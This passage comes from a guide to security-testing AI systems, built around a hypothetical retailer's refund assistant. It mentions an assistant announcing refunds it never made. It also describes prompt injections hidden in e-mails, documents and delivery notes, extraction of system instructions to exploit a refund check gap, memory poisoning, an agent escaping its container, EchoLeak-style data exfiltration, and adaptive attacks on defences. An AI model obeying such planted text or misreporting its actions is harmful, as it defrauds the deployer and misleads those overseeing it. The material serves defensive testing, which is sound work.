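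OWASP (2025) also has a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025 with input from over 100 contributors. Its entries are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain flaws, unexpected code execution, poisoning of memory and context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. The retailer has only one agent, so its testers can skip communication between agents, but they should test whether an attacker could exploit a refund clerk's trust in the agent. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a finance clerk who approves a fraudulent payment because an assistant reports that it has verified the policy requirements, when a poisoned memory entry influenced the check.

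Both lists are meant to raise awareness, as OWASP acknowledges, and an entry such as "excessive agency" isn't a procedure a tester can carry out. The OWASP AI Testing Guide is closer to a working manual. OWASP (2025) released version 1 on 26 November 2025 and calls it a standard, though strictly it is a guideline. It has 32 tests, with 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for infrastructure and five for data. They include prompt injection, membership inference and supply-chain tampering, but also content bias, hallucinations and explainability, because the guide covers trustworthiness in general. The retailer should say in the contract whether it wants the last three as well, since a security firm may not be the best judge of whether an explanation is clear.

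### Conventional flaws first

Testers should usually look for conventional security flaws before they attack the model. These tests are cheaper, their results are easier to repeat, and they show how much damage an attacker could do by manipulating the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions and to restrict what the model can do when that happens. Testers can check those restrictions without first getting past the instructions themselves.

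Testers could, for example, send a refund request straight to the payment service, in the format the assistant would use, with an order number that does not exist. If the service pays, the retailer has a serious flaw, even if the model resists hostile e-mails well. OWASP recommends such direct tests because an attacker can override a rule that exists only in the model's instructions. It also suggests first confirming that each control works in normal use, so that testers do not mistake a control that was never switched on for one that failed under attack.

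The software that opens attachments, searches documents and displays replies needs the same tests as it would in any other application. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a generative-AI video-processing service that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. Microsoft's testers scanned the services behind the application, uploaded a specially crafted video playlist file, and checked the responses for details of internal resources. The old version had a server-side request forgery flaw, which let an outsider make the server send requests to addresses that only the server could reach. An attacker could have used the flaw to gain higher privileges. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

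The generative model played no part in this attack, and a team that tested only prompts would have missed it. Encrypted traffic can have similar weaknesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite researchers who reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the lengths of the tokens in transit. The fix was to change how the service transmitted its data.

### Testing the machine-learning flaws

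OWASP's procedure for testing prompt injection starts with a collection of known attacks from a public repository or a testing tool. The testers set aside attacks the retailer would tolerate, such as getting the assistant to write a rude limerick. They then adapt the rest to the target, which takes more skill. For example, they might change a generic attack designed to produce offensive text into one designed to obtain a refund for an order the attacker controls.

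The tester needs a way to detect whether each attack succeeded. In one of OWASP's examples, the tester asks for somebody's phone number and counts any series of digits in the reply as a success. Nearly every reply from the retailer's assistant contains an order number, so this rule would wrongly flag nearly all of them as leaks. For attacks on the assistant's tools, the payment service's records are better evidence than the reply, because the assistant may announce a refund it never made or make one without mentioning it.

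The attack should also take the same route as a real one, through the mailbox and all its filters. To test the document search, the testers would put a marked instruction in a document and upload the document in the usual way. They would first check whether the system retrieves the passage, and only then whether the model follows the instruction. If they skipped the first check, a document that never reached the index would make the model look resistant to the attack.

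An assistant that refuses a request in the first e-mail may grant it in the tenth, after the customer has gradually changed the story. OWASP therefore recommends testing single messages and long conversations separately. It also recommends testing the people who approve an agent's actions. If a clerk must confirm every refund above 200 euros, for instance, the testers could check whether she still reads the requests properly after the fiftieth.

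The retailer trained its model further on past refund cases. Unlike an outsider, the testers can give the model the opening words of some e-mails from those cases and see whether it completes them with a real customer's details.

Some assistants store notes from one conversation for use in later ones. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which an attacker's text entered the long-term memory and the assistant followed it weeks later. A test e-mail could likewise distort the results of later tests, or affect a real customer after testing ends. Testers should reset the memory before each run, unless the memory itself is the target. In that case they would plant a note, wait, and return from a different account to see whether the note has any effect.

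The developer may also change the hosted model during the test, whereas in a conventional test the client can usually postpone its updates for three weeks. If the retailer uses a fixed version in production, the testers should use the same one. If not, they can send the same 20 e-mails every morning and look for a sudden change in the results.

A single success or failure means little when a model's outputs vary, so the testers repeat each attack. The number of repetitions they need depends on the attack success rate they hope to detect.

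### Automated tools and human testers

Testers can use software to automate large tests, such as one that requires 15,000 e-mails. PyRIT, an open-source framework from Microsoft, includes collections of prompts, converters that rewrite them (for example, by encoding the text), attack strategies, and scorers that judge the outputs. A tester could give it the goal of obtaining an undeserved refund from the assistant being tested. One model would then write an e-mail, a second would score the assistant's reply, and the first would use the score to try again.

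Garak, an open-source tool from Nvidia, is more like a conventional vulnerability scanner. It sends batches of prepared attacks, called probes, to a model, runs detectors on the outputs and reports how often each probe succeeded. This makes it easy to repeat known attacks after every update, but the scan does not test the retailer's refund rules unless somebody writes probes for them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that PyRIT helped them move from fully manual probing to testing with automated support, but they warn against using it to replace people entirely. Model-based scorers worked well on simple questions, such as whether a reply contained hate speech. They were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the team called in experts. The team also relied on people to set priorities, design attacks on whole systems and judge how a distressed user might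 take a chatbot's reply.

Models have improved a great deal since that account appeared in January 2025, so they can probably now do some of the tasks it says need a person, especially designing multi-step attacks. People are harder to replace in deciding what counts as harm. If the assistant promises a customer a refund outside the policy, someone has to know whether the promise is legally binding and whether the retailer would honour it even if it isn't.

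### Chaining the two kinds of flaw

In AI systems, a chain of flaws often crosses from the model to ordinary software and back. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an example from one of Microsoft's operations. The testers first used prompt injections in languages with little training data to learn the names of the application's internal functions. They then hid instructions in material the system would read, so that the model wrote a script calling those functions. When the script ran, it sent out users' private data. The testers wrote all the prompts by hand.

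Sotiropoulos gives another case, in which researchers attacked Auto-GPT, an early program that let a language model carry out tasks on its own. Auto-GPT visited a web page the researchers controlled and followed an instruction there to download and run a script. The script ran in a container, which is supposed to isolate a program from the rest of the computer, but configuration errors let the researchers' code escape to the host machine. The attack would have done much less harm if Auto-GPT had ignored the instruction or the container had been configured correctly.

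The testers might start their attack on the retailer by getting the assistant to reveal its instructions, and learn from them that the payment service does not check refunds below 50 euros. They would then put a request for a 49-euro refund in a delivery note, where the mail filter can't catch it, and ask the assistant about the order. The leaked instructions and the unfiltered note might both seem trivial if they were rated separately.

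In conventional software, a link in such a chain usually works until somebody fixes it, but a link that depends on the model may work only occasionally. The testers should therefore run the whole chain several times and record how often each link works. Some links need to work only once. After the fraudster learns about the 50-euro limit, for example, he doesn't need to extract the instructions again.

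### Recording evidence, cleaning up and retesting

A screenshot of a bad reply is poor evidence because the retailer may send the same e-mail and get a good reply. OWASP asks testers to report the steps to reproduce each finding and how often those steps worked. The testers should also keep the exact input, the date, the model version, the assistant's instructions at the time, the contents of its memory, and the log of every tool it used.

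After a conventional test, the testers delete their accounts and remove any files they left behind. After testing an AI assistant, they also have to clear its memory and withdraw the documents they planted. Deleting the original document may not be enough, since the search index or a cache can keep a copy. OWASP recommends checking for such copies. If the testers put an unusual word in everything they planted, they can search for that word afterwards to find what remains.

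Test attacks left in the retailer's archive of customer e-mails are easier to forget. If the company later uses the archive to train the model further, the training data could include thousands of these attacks, some followed by a refund the assistant should have refused. Removing them is a sensible precaution, because Souly and colleagues found in their poisoning experiments that a few hundred documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

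Retesting a fix for a missing check in the payment service is much the same as in any other penetration test. If the flaw is in the model, blocking the original e-mail proves very little, because the repair may block only that wording. The testers need new versions of the attack, written with knowledge of the repair. They also need ordinary e-mails from honest customers, since an assistant that refuses every refund would pass a test consisting only of attacks.

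If the developer has replaced the model in the meantime, an attack may fail for reasons unrelated to the repair. Where possible, the testers should try the attack on the new model both with and without the repair.

A system still needs testing after a retest. Bullwinkel and colleagues favour repeated rounds of attack and repair, partly because a repair can introduce new risks. OWASP recommends running the tests regularly, at least before each deployment.

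### Microsoft's account of testing 100 products

Bullwinkel and colleagues based their advice on more than 80 operations, which had covered over 100 generative AI products by October 2024. Some were standalone models and others were complete applications, such as Microsoft's Copilot assistants. In 2021 the team worked mainly on application security, but it later spent a growing share of its time on harmful content. The team looks for flaws and leaves the repairs to the product teams.

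Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons, several of them about where to spend effort. One is to consider what a model can do before choosing attacks. A large model may be able to decode instructions written in base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, but a small model may not, so testing the small one with encoded attacks would waste time. Among Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak.

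The team also recommends trying crude methods first. One model that accepted text and images usually refused harmful requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on an image. Translation, another well-known trick, worked less well than the team expected against the Phi-3.5 models. The models' safety training was only in English, yet their refusals carried over well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The team did not establish whether this also holds for languages with less training data.

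The account is a report of experience, not a controlled study. It gives no overall count of flaws or success rates, it covers only Microsoft's own products, and the team selected the five cases it describes in detail. It is good evidence that certain attacks work on real products but little evidence of how common the flaws are. Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice* (2025), which describes a course the same team taught, adds that the team had assessed every high-risk AI system at Microsoft over the previous year. The course covers conventional flaws, AI-specific flaws and harmful content together, as the team's earlier account does.

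### Testing a predictive model

A bank's fraud detector takes the details of a payment and returns a score. It does not hold conversations, read documents or use tools, so testers have fewer attack routes to map and can define success more easily. They succeed if they get a fraudulent payment scored as legitimate.

The main difficulty is deciding which inputs a real attacker could produce. A thief can change the amount and time of a payment but not the age of the victim's account. OWASP recommends that testers define these limits before they begin. For an image classifier, the limits depend on how the image reaches the model. An attacker who can only hold something up to a low-resolution camera has little control over individual pixels, so an attack that relies on tiny pixel changes may work only in the laboratory.

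Testers then search within those limits for inputs that fool the model. They use its parameters only if a real attacker could obtain them, and otherwise work from its outputs or a substitute model. They can also try changes that someone who knows the field would expect to work. Free software such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, developed at IBM Research, implements many published attacks. Testers also check whether the system detects or slows down the search, since thousands of nearly identical payments should look suspicious.

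OWASP illustrates the method with a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester assumes that nobody can steal the model and tries to fool it using only its outputs. This produces a few wrong answers, but they are harmless or come from pictures that no attacker could realistically submit. The tester then finds a database of horse pictures with ages and trains a substitute model on it, because the likely attacker is a machine-learning expert with several days to spare. Some of the pictures that fool the substitute also fool the original. One of them has unacceptable consequences, so the system fails the test.

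## What a test result shows

One successful attack proves that a system can fail, so a single picture was enough for OWASP's testers to fail the model that estimates horses' ages. If they had found no such picture, they could not have passed the model with the same confidence, because an unsuccessful attack proves only that this attack did not work on this occasion.

However, a single success is weak evidence of how often an attack works. If one of 300 hostile e-mails gets a refund from the retailer's assistant, the true success rate could be from about 0.01% to 1.8%.

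### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose the testers send 300 hostile e-mails and none of them obtains a refund. Assume for the moment that the attempts are independent, so that each has the same chance p of success whatever happened to the others. The probability that all of them fail is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the success rate p were 1%, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. At any higher p, it would be lower. The testers can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the success rate, though the true rate may be far lower or even zero. The "rule of three" approximates this bound as 3/n after n failures and no successes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for trials in which no patient suffered a given side effect. It also advises researchers to check how thoroughly the side effect was looked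 for.

By the same equation, if each e-mail has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ chance of at least one success, which is about 95%. So 300 clean attempts cannot rule out a flaw that an equally persistent attacker would very likely find. The same is true of a longer test if the attacker also makes more attempts. After 3,000 clean attempts the bound is 0.1%, and at that rate there is again about a 95% chance that at least one of 3,000 attacks succeeds.

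To be confident that an attacker with 300 attempts has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding, the testers need to show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.017%. That takes about 17,500 attempts without a success, or 58 times as many as the attacker makes. The retailer's test plan already includes 15,000 e-mails, so it could run that many. The weakness of this calculation is that it assumes the attempts are independent.

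### Why real attempts are not independent

If testers send an assistant the same attack e-mail 300 times, they learn a lot about how well that e-mail works but almost nothing about how others would do. Sending 30 different e-mails ten times each is better, but it still tests only 30 attacks. The chance of success also depends on the attacker's goal, since an assistant may readily reveal a delivery date but hardly ever issue a false refund.

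According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent and each had a 4.7% chance of success, the figures would be 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The most likely explanation for the difference is that some targets are easy to breach and others very hard, so the targets left after the early attempts are mostly the hard ones.

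Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a formula. If θᵢ is the chance that one attempt on target i succeeds, the expected share of targets broken after N attempts is the average of

1 − (1 − θᵢ)ᴺ

over all the targets. They assume that the θᵢ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of targets still unbroken is then roughly C × N^(−α), where C and α are constants estimated from a small test. With α = 0.5, for example, an attacker has to quadruple the number of attempts to halve the number of unbroken targets.

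Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 harmful requests, with three automated attack methods and two older models, using 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000. A simple extrapolation, which assumed that each request's observed success rate was its true rate, was wrong by 12 percentage points on average. Its predictions were too low because it assumed that a request that had failed 100 times would never succeed. The new method was wrong by less than two points. The ranking of attacks could also change with the number of attempts. One attack that did worse than another on a single attempt had overtaken it by the 15th. A table of single-attempt success rates can therefore mislead a buyer about which attack to worry about. But the new method still assumes that attempts on the same request are independent of each other, which fits an attacker who tries variations at random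 better than one who learns from earlier attempts.

A clean result also applies only to the setting tested. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The rule of three would have given an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate per attempt in the coding environment, but that bound did not apply to the graphical interface.

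### NIST's agent-hijacking tests

Attackers who see why one attempt failed can write a better one. In January 2025 NIST published an experiment that shows how much difference this can make. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to indirect prompt injection. The testers used AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings: office work, travel, Slack messaging and banking. An attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task while working on a legitimate one.

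The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the office tasks. They tested the new attacks on office tasks they had set aside, to avoid fitting the attacks to the test. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. The model was the same throughout, so the first figure was low mostly because the attacks were old.

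CAISI also examined five hostile tasks separately. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt at every task had a 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. The average does not show these differences. Attackers often got the agent to download and run a malicious script, which could give them control of the user's computer, but they seldom got it to steal files on a large scale.

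Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the 81% figure does not indicate how current models would do. Later work on defences shows that the reason for testing with new attacks still holds.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some added instructions to the prompt, and others trained the model on known attacks, used a separate filter, or relied on a check the attacker was not supposed to know about. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

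For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to beat it, then tuned the attack to that defence. They used three automated methods and more than 500 human attackers from an online competition. Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time. Against two defences based on prompts, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to more than 95% with tuned ones. Against one specially trained model, it rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four filters failed 71% of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

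Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. One defence failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and 95% of the time against one who knew its full design.

These results are strong evidence that the original evaluations were too easy. They are weaker evidence about what a real criminal could do, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break. They also followed each defence's own test procedure, so the success rates cannot be used to rank the defences. They think filters are still worth having against unsophisticated attackers. An experiment of this kind cannot certify a defence, and can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as they put it.

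Since then, fixed attacks have largely stopped working on the leading models. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested three recent Anthropic models with ready-made disguises such as ciphers and role-play. It made about 50,000 attempts on each model and confirmed success in at most 0.2% of them. Nearly all the jailbreaks it confirmed came from attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt after a refusal, usually only once or twice. Some automated methods have also become less effective. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapted two well-known ones to agents, and others cite it as evidence that attacks calculated from a model's parameters work less well on larger, newer models.

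The best update to the 2025 study is Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). It used 16 AI agents that worked in pairs, shared notes and could see which attempts had come closest to succeeding. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make a model use a tool unrelated to the user's request. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the agents try to make the model record a blood-pressure reading. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the model resisted every attempt.

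| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

In the second-to-last row, the weaker attacker broke none of the 100 scenarios, so the rule of three would have put the upper bound on its success rate at 3%. The stronger attacker broke 13 scenarios with the same number of attempts, and 34 with about twice as many. The 3% bound was calculated correctly, but it applied only to the attacker tested.

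The experiment probably overstates the danger to a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini defences that sit outside the model. They also deliberately chose harmless goals, so the test did not measure whether the model would refuse an obvious theft. In a separate test with those defences on, a different attacking model succeeded against an older Gemini model in six of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

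### Public competitions

A competition can bring in more ideas than any one team has. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated deployments for prizes worth $171,800. They made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of which succeeded, and they got every model to break its rules in every deployment.

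Dividing successes by attempts gives a success rate of 3.4%, but Zou and colleagues report an average of 12.7% because they count by user session. By session, indirect prompt injection succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but a buyer comparing two test reports needs to know what each tester divided by.

The organisers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Most models broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. This is a fair measure of what an attacker with a library of proven attacks could do. It is a weaker measure of what a beginner could do, because the library leaves out the attempts that failed.

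*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 464 participants, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and gave the user no sign of it. Of the attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. The lower rates do not prove that models had improved since 2025, because the scenarios and the definition of success had also changed.

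The attempts in this competition were not independent. On some models, successes rose sharply at about the time participants found a template that worked widely. One person produced a family of 63 almost identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless give a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the success rate of attacks on agents that use tools. An interval that narrow makes sense only if the attempts are independent. The real uncertainty must be larger, because a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results and might not have entered.

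The competition also produced good evidence about how attacks transfer between models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A retailer should therefore take seriously an attack that has beaten a robust model elsewhere, and should not be much reassured if its assistant withstands attacks gathered from weak ones.

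Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely know that much, but they may have better tools than the participants, so "upper bound" is too strong.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition regularly, most recently in August 2026, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents as companies sell them. Old entries quickly become less effective. Kurakin and colleagues note that they now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. These include the Gemini 4 generation, which Kurakin and colleagues' own agents went on to break. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the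 follow-up to its 2025 tests, recommends competitions because real adversaries keep adapting their techniques to the target, which a fixed test cannot do.

### Vassilev's argument that no guardrails are complete

All this evidence concerns particular models and defences. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST and the lead author of its taxonomy of attacks, argues that no future defence will hold either. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), he adapts a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which says, roughly, that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics.

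1. Every guardrail is a computation. Vassilev models it as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify.
2. If prompts can be of any length, there are infinitely many forbidden ones, because adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden prompt.
3. For any number n, there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. Some forbidden prompt x is therefore beyond all of them, and the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n bits" is true.
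4. Suppose the checker could verify a statement of this kind. Somebody could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts one, and prints the prompt in question. To write this program down takes a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ n bits for the number n. For large n the program is much shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program so short can print, which is a contradiction.
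5. Every checker therefore misses some truths about forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy.

A second theorem extends this to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. That limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, but there are still far too many to test.

Steps 1 to 4 follow a known proof by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, but step 5 has a problem. The checker cannot verify a truth about how complex a prompt is, whereas a guardrail has to decide whether the prompt is forbidden. A filter that rejected every prompt would stop all the forbidden ones without verifying anything about complexity. Such a filter would be useless, but it is a counterexample to the conclusion as stated, so the proof needs a further premise about the honest requests that a useful system must answer. Also, when prompts have a maximum length,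 a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, although it is too long for a developer to write out in practice.

The conclusion may well be true anyway. Vassilev also gives a more ordinary reason for it, the ambiguity of language. A request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and a filter that checks only the words cannot always distinguish between them. Together, this ambiguity and the 12 broken defences are a better reason than the theorem to doubt that any fixed set of guardrails is complete.

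### The cost of finding a bypass

A system can be hard to break even if every guardrail has a bypass. Some string of characters opens every password-protected account, but a long random password is still secure because an attacker would take too long to find it. Vassilev accepts this. The proof gives no method for finding a forbidden prompt that works, and he points out that new rules make the attacker's job harder because prompts that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones.

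Unlike a wrong password, a failed prompt can help an attacker find one that works. The agents in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment got partial credit for near misses and could build on them. A fraudster who e-mails the retailer sees only the assistant's reply, so finding a prompt that works would presumably take longer. How much longer is unknown, because few studies measure how much money or how many working hours an attack takes.

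When NIST announced Vassilev's result in June 2026, its advice centred on making new exploits cost more to find than attackers can spend. To do this, an organisation needs red teams that keep looking for new attacks, guardrails that it updates whenever the teams find one, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

The argument for continuous testing is stronger than the evidence for it. An unchanged system can become easier to attack as attackers' tools improve. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, withstood three weaker attacking models but lost to a stronger one. A retailer that left its assistant unchanged for a year would face attackers with better tools, and perhaps attacks that others had already perfected on other companies' assistants.

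Monitoring also limits how many attempts an attacker gets. If the retailer blocks an account after five suspicious e-mails, a fraudster whose attempts succeed 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once per account, compared with 95% over 300 attempts. The fraudster can open more accounts, so the retailer has to look for similar e-mails across accounts. The retailer cannot detect a fraudster who practises on another shop's assistant built on the same model.

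Updating is the least certain part of the advice. Nasr and colleagues found that training a model on known attacks gave it little protection against new ones, and NIST gives no figures for how much more effort an attack takes after an update. Limiting the damage depends less on guessing what attackers will try next. For example, the payment service can check every refund against an order.

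## How serious a finding is, and whether it can be fixed

A retailer that receives 40 findings cannot fix them all at once, so testers rate each one for severity. Severity combines how much harm a flaw could do with how easily an attacker could use it. Risk also depends on how likely anyone is to try and how much the owner could lose.

### How CVSS works

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams publishes the usual severity scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The CVSS specification has four groups of metrics. Base metrics describe the flaw itself, threat metrics cover whether attackers are using it, and environmental metrics adjust the score to one owner's circumstances. Supplemental metrics add information without changing the score.

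FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that the base score measures severity, not risk. Most organisations still look only at the base score. Christopher Turner, an adviser to NIST's National Vulnerability Database, calls this "simply incorrect" in README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed*.

The table scores a hostile e-mail to two versions of the retailer's assistant, using the base metrics that Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists for CVSS version 4.0. The first can only look up orders and reply. The second can also issue refunds, and the payment service counts as part of the system.

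| Metric | Possible values | Read-only assistant | Assistant with refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network, adjacent, local, physical | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low, high | Low | Low |
| Attack requirements | None, present | None | None |
| Privileges required | None, low, high | Low (a customer account) | Low |
| User interaction | None, passive, active | None | None |
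| Harm to confidentiality | None, low, high | Low (one customer's address) | Low |
| Harm to integrity | None, low, high | None | High (false refunds) |
| Harm to availability | None, low, high | None | None |
| The same three harms to other systems | None, low, high | None | None |
| **Base score** | 0 to 10 | **5.3 (Medium)** | **7.1 (High)** |

Scores from 4.0 count as Medium, from 7.0 as High and from 9.0 as Critical. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to also publish the choices behind it, in a short code called a vector. This rule is sensible because testers can disagree about the choices. A tester who thought the read-only assistant could leak every customer's address would rate the harm to confidentiality as high, raising the score to 7.1.

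### Where CVSS fits machine-learning flaws badly

The base metrics have no place for an attack success rate. The closest metric is "attack requirements", which covers conditions that must hold before an attack can work. Sysdig, a security company, gives the example of a race condition. A tester could treat the model's random choice of words as such a condition and mark the requirement as present, but an e-mail that works half the time would get the same mark as one that works once in 10,000 attempts.

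CVSS handles harm that depends on an agent's permissions better than its critics suggest. The two assistants in the table get clearly different scores because the tester scored the whole system. Scoring is harder for the developer of the underlying model. If hundreds of companies use the model, one to summarise recipes and another to move money, no single base score fits the flaw everywhere, so each deployer would have to work out its own.

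CVSS scores also usually come with a list of faulty versions, so users can tell whether they have one. But a hosted model may change without a new version number, and the retailer's instructions and tools may change too, so the score may describe a system that is no longer in use.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a user's e-mails and documents. The research group Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Willison (2025) explains that attackers exploit such flaws by getting hostile instructions into the text that the model reads. The model then looks up private data and puts it into the address of a web link that leads to the attacker's server. The user usually has to click the link, but EchoLeak allowed a "zero-click" attack, which needed no action from the victim.

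Willison blames such leaks on the combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three. Ordinary access rules did not stop the leak because the user was entitled to see the private data. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Aim Labs objected that an outsider's e-mail should not be able to reach privileged data through the model at all. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that the researchers named this type of flaw an "LLM Scope Violation".

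Microsoft classified EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of flaws) under an older category, the failure to neutralise special elements in text, as in SQL injection (record reproduced in GCVE, 2025). The remedy for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection, although the classification suggests it would.

The record also has two scores, both under CVSS 3.1. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, which is Critical, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which is High. They agreed on how easy the attack was, worth 3.9 points, and on the severe loss of confidentiality. Microsoft also recorded a small loss of integrity and judged that the harm reached beyond Copilot to other systems. This raised the impact from 3.6 points to 4.7 and, under the rules of version 3.1, multiplied the total by 1.08:

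- National Vulnerability Database: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5
- Microsoft: (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08 ≈ 9.3

The two parties scored the same attack with the same rules, but they put the flaw in different severity bands because they reasonably disagreed about whether a user's mailbox is part of Copilot or another system.

Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public heard of it. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to the company, nobody had exploited the flaw and customers did not need to do anything. Hosting the software had the advantage that nobody was left running the old version. But the record gives no version number for the affected product, so customers cannot use it to check which version was faulty or when their own service changed. Microsoft described the flaw as fully mitigated, a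 claim that covers the route Aim Labs reported but not prompt injection in general.

### OWASP's AIVSS

OWASP has proposed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) as an addition to CVSS for AI agents. The project's leader, Huang (2026), announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. In November 2025, OWASP expected to publish version 1.0 in 2026 (*OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats*, 2025), but 0.8 still appears to be the latest version.

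OWASP assumes that an agent's abilities amplify ordinary flaws. An SQL injection flaw in a reporting tool may expose a database, but the same flaw could do more damage in an agent that can read the database, interpret it and e-mail the results to a competitor. Lakera, which sells AI security, also argues in *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* that a flaw that looks moderate can become catastrophic once an agent acts on it.

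The tester starts with the CVSS 4.0 score, B, and rates ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1. If F is the sum of these ratings, the score is

AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T] × M

T, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that it works, and 0.50 if it is only theoretical. The first two values are close because a prompt injection is often just text that anyone can copy. M is 1.00 when protection is absent or weak, 0.83 when it is partial, and 0.67 when it is strong and validated. Testers use 0.97 for T and 1.00 for M unless they have evidence for another value.

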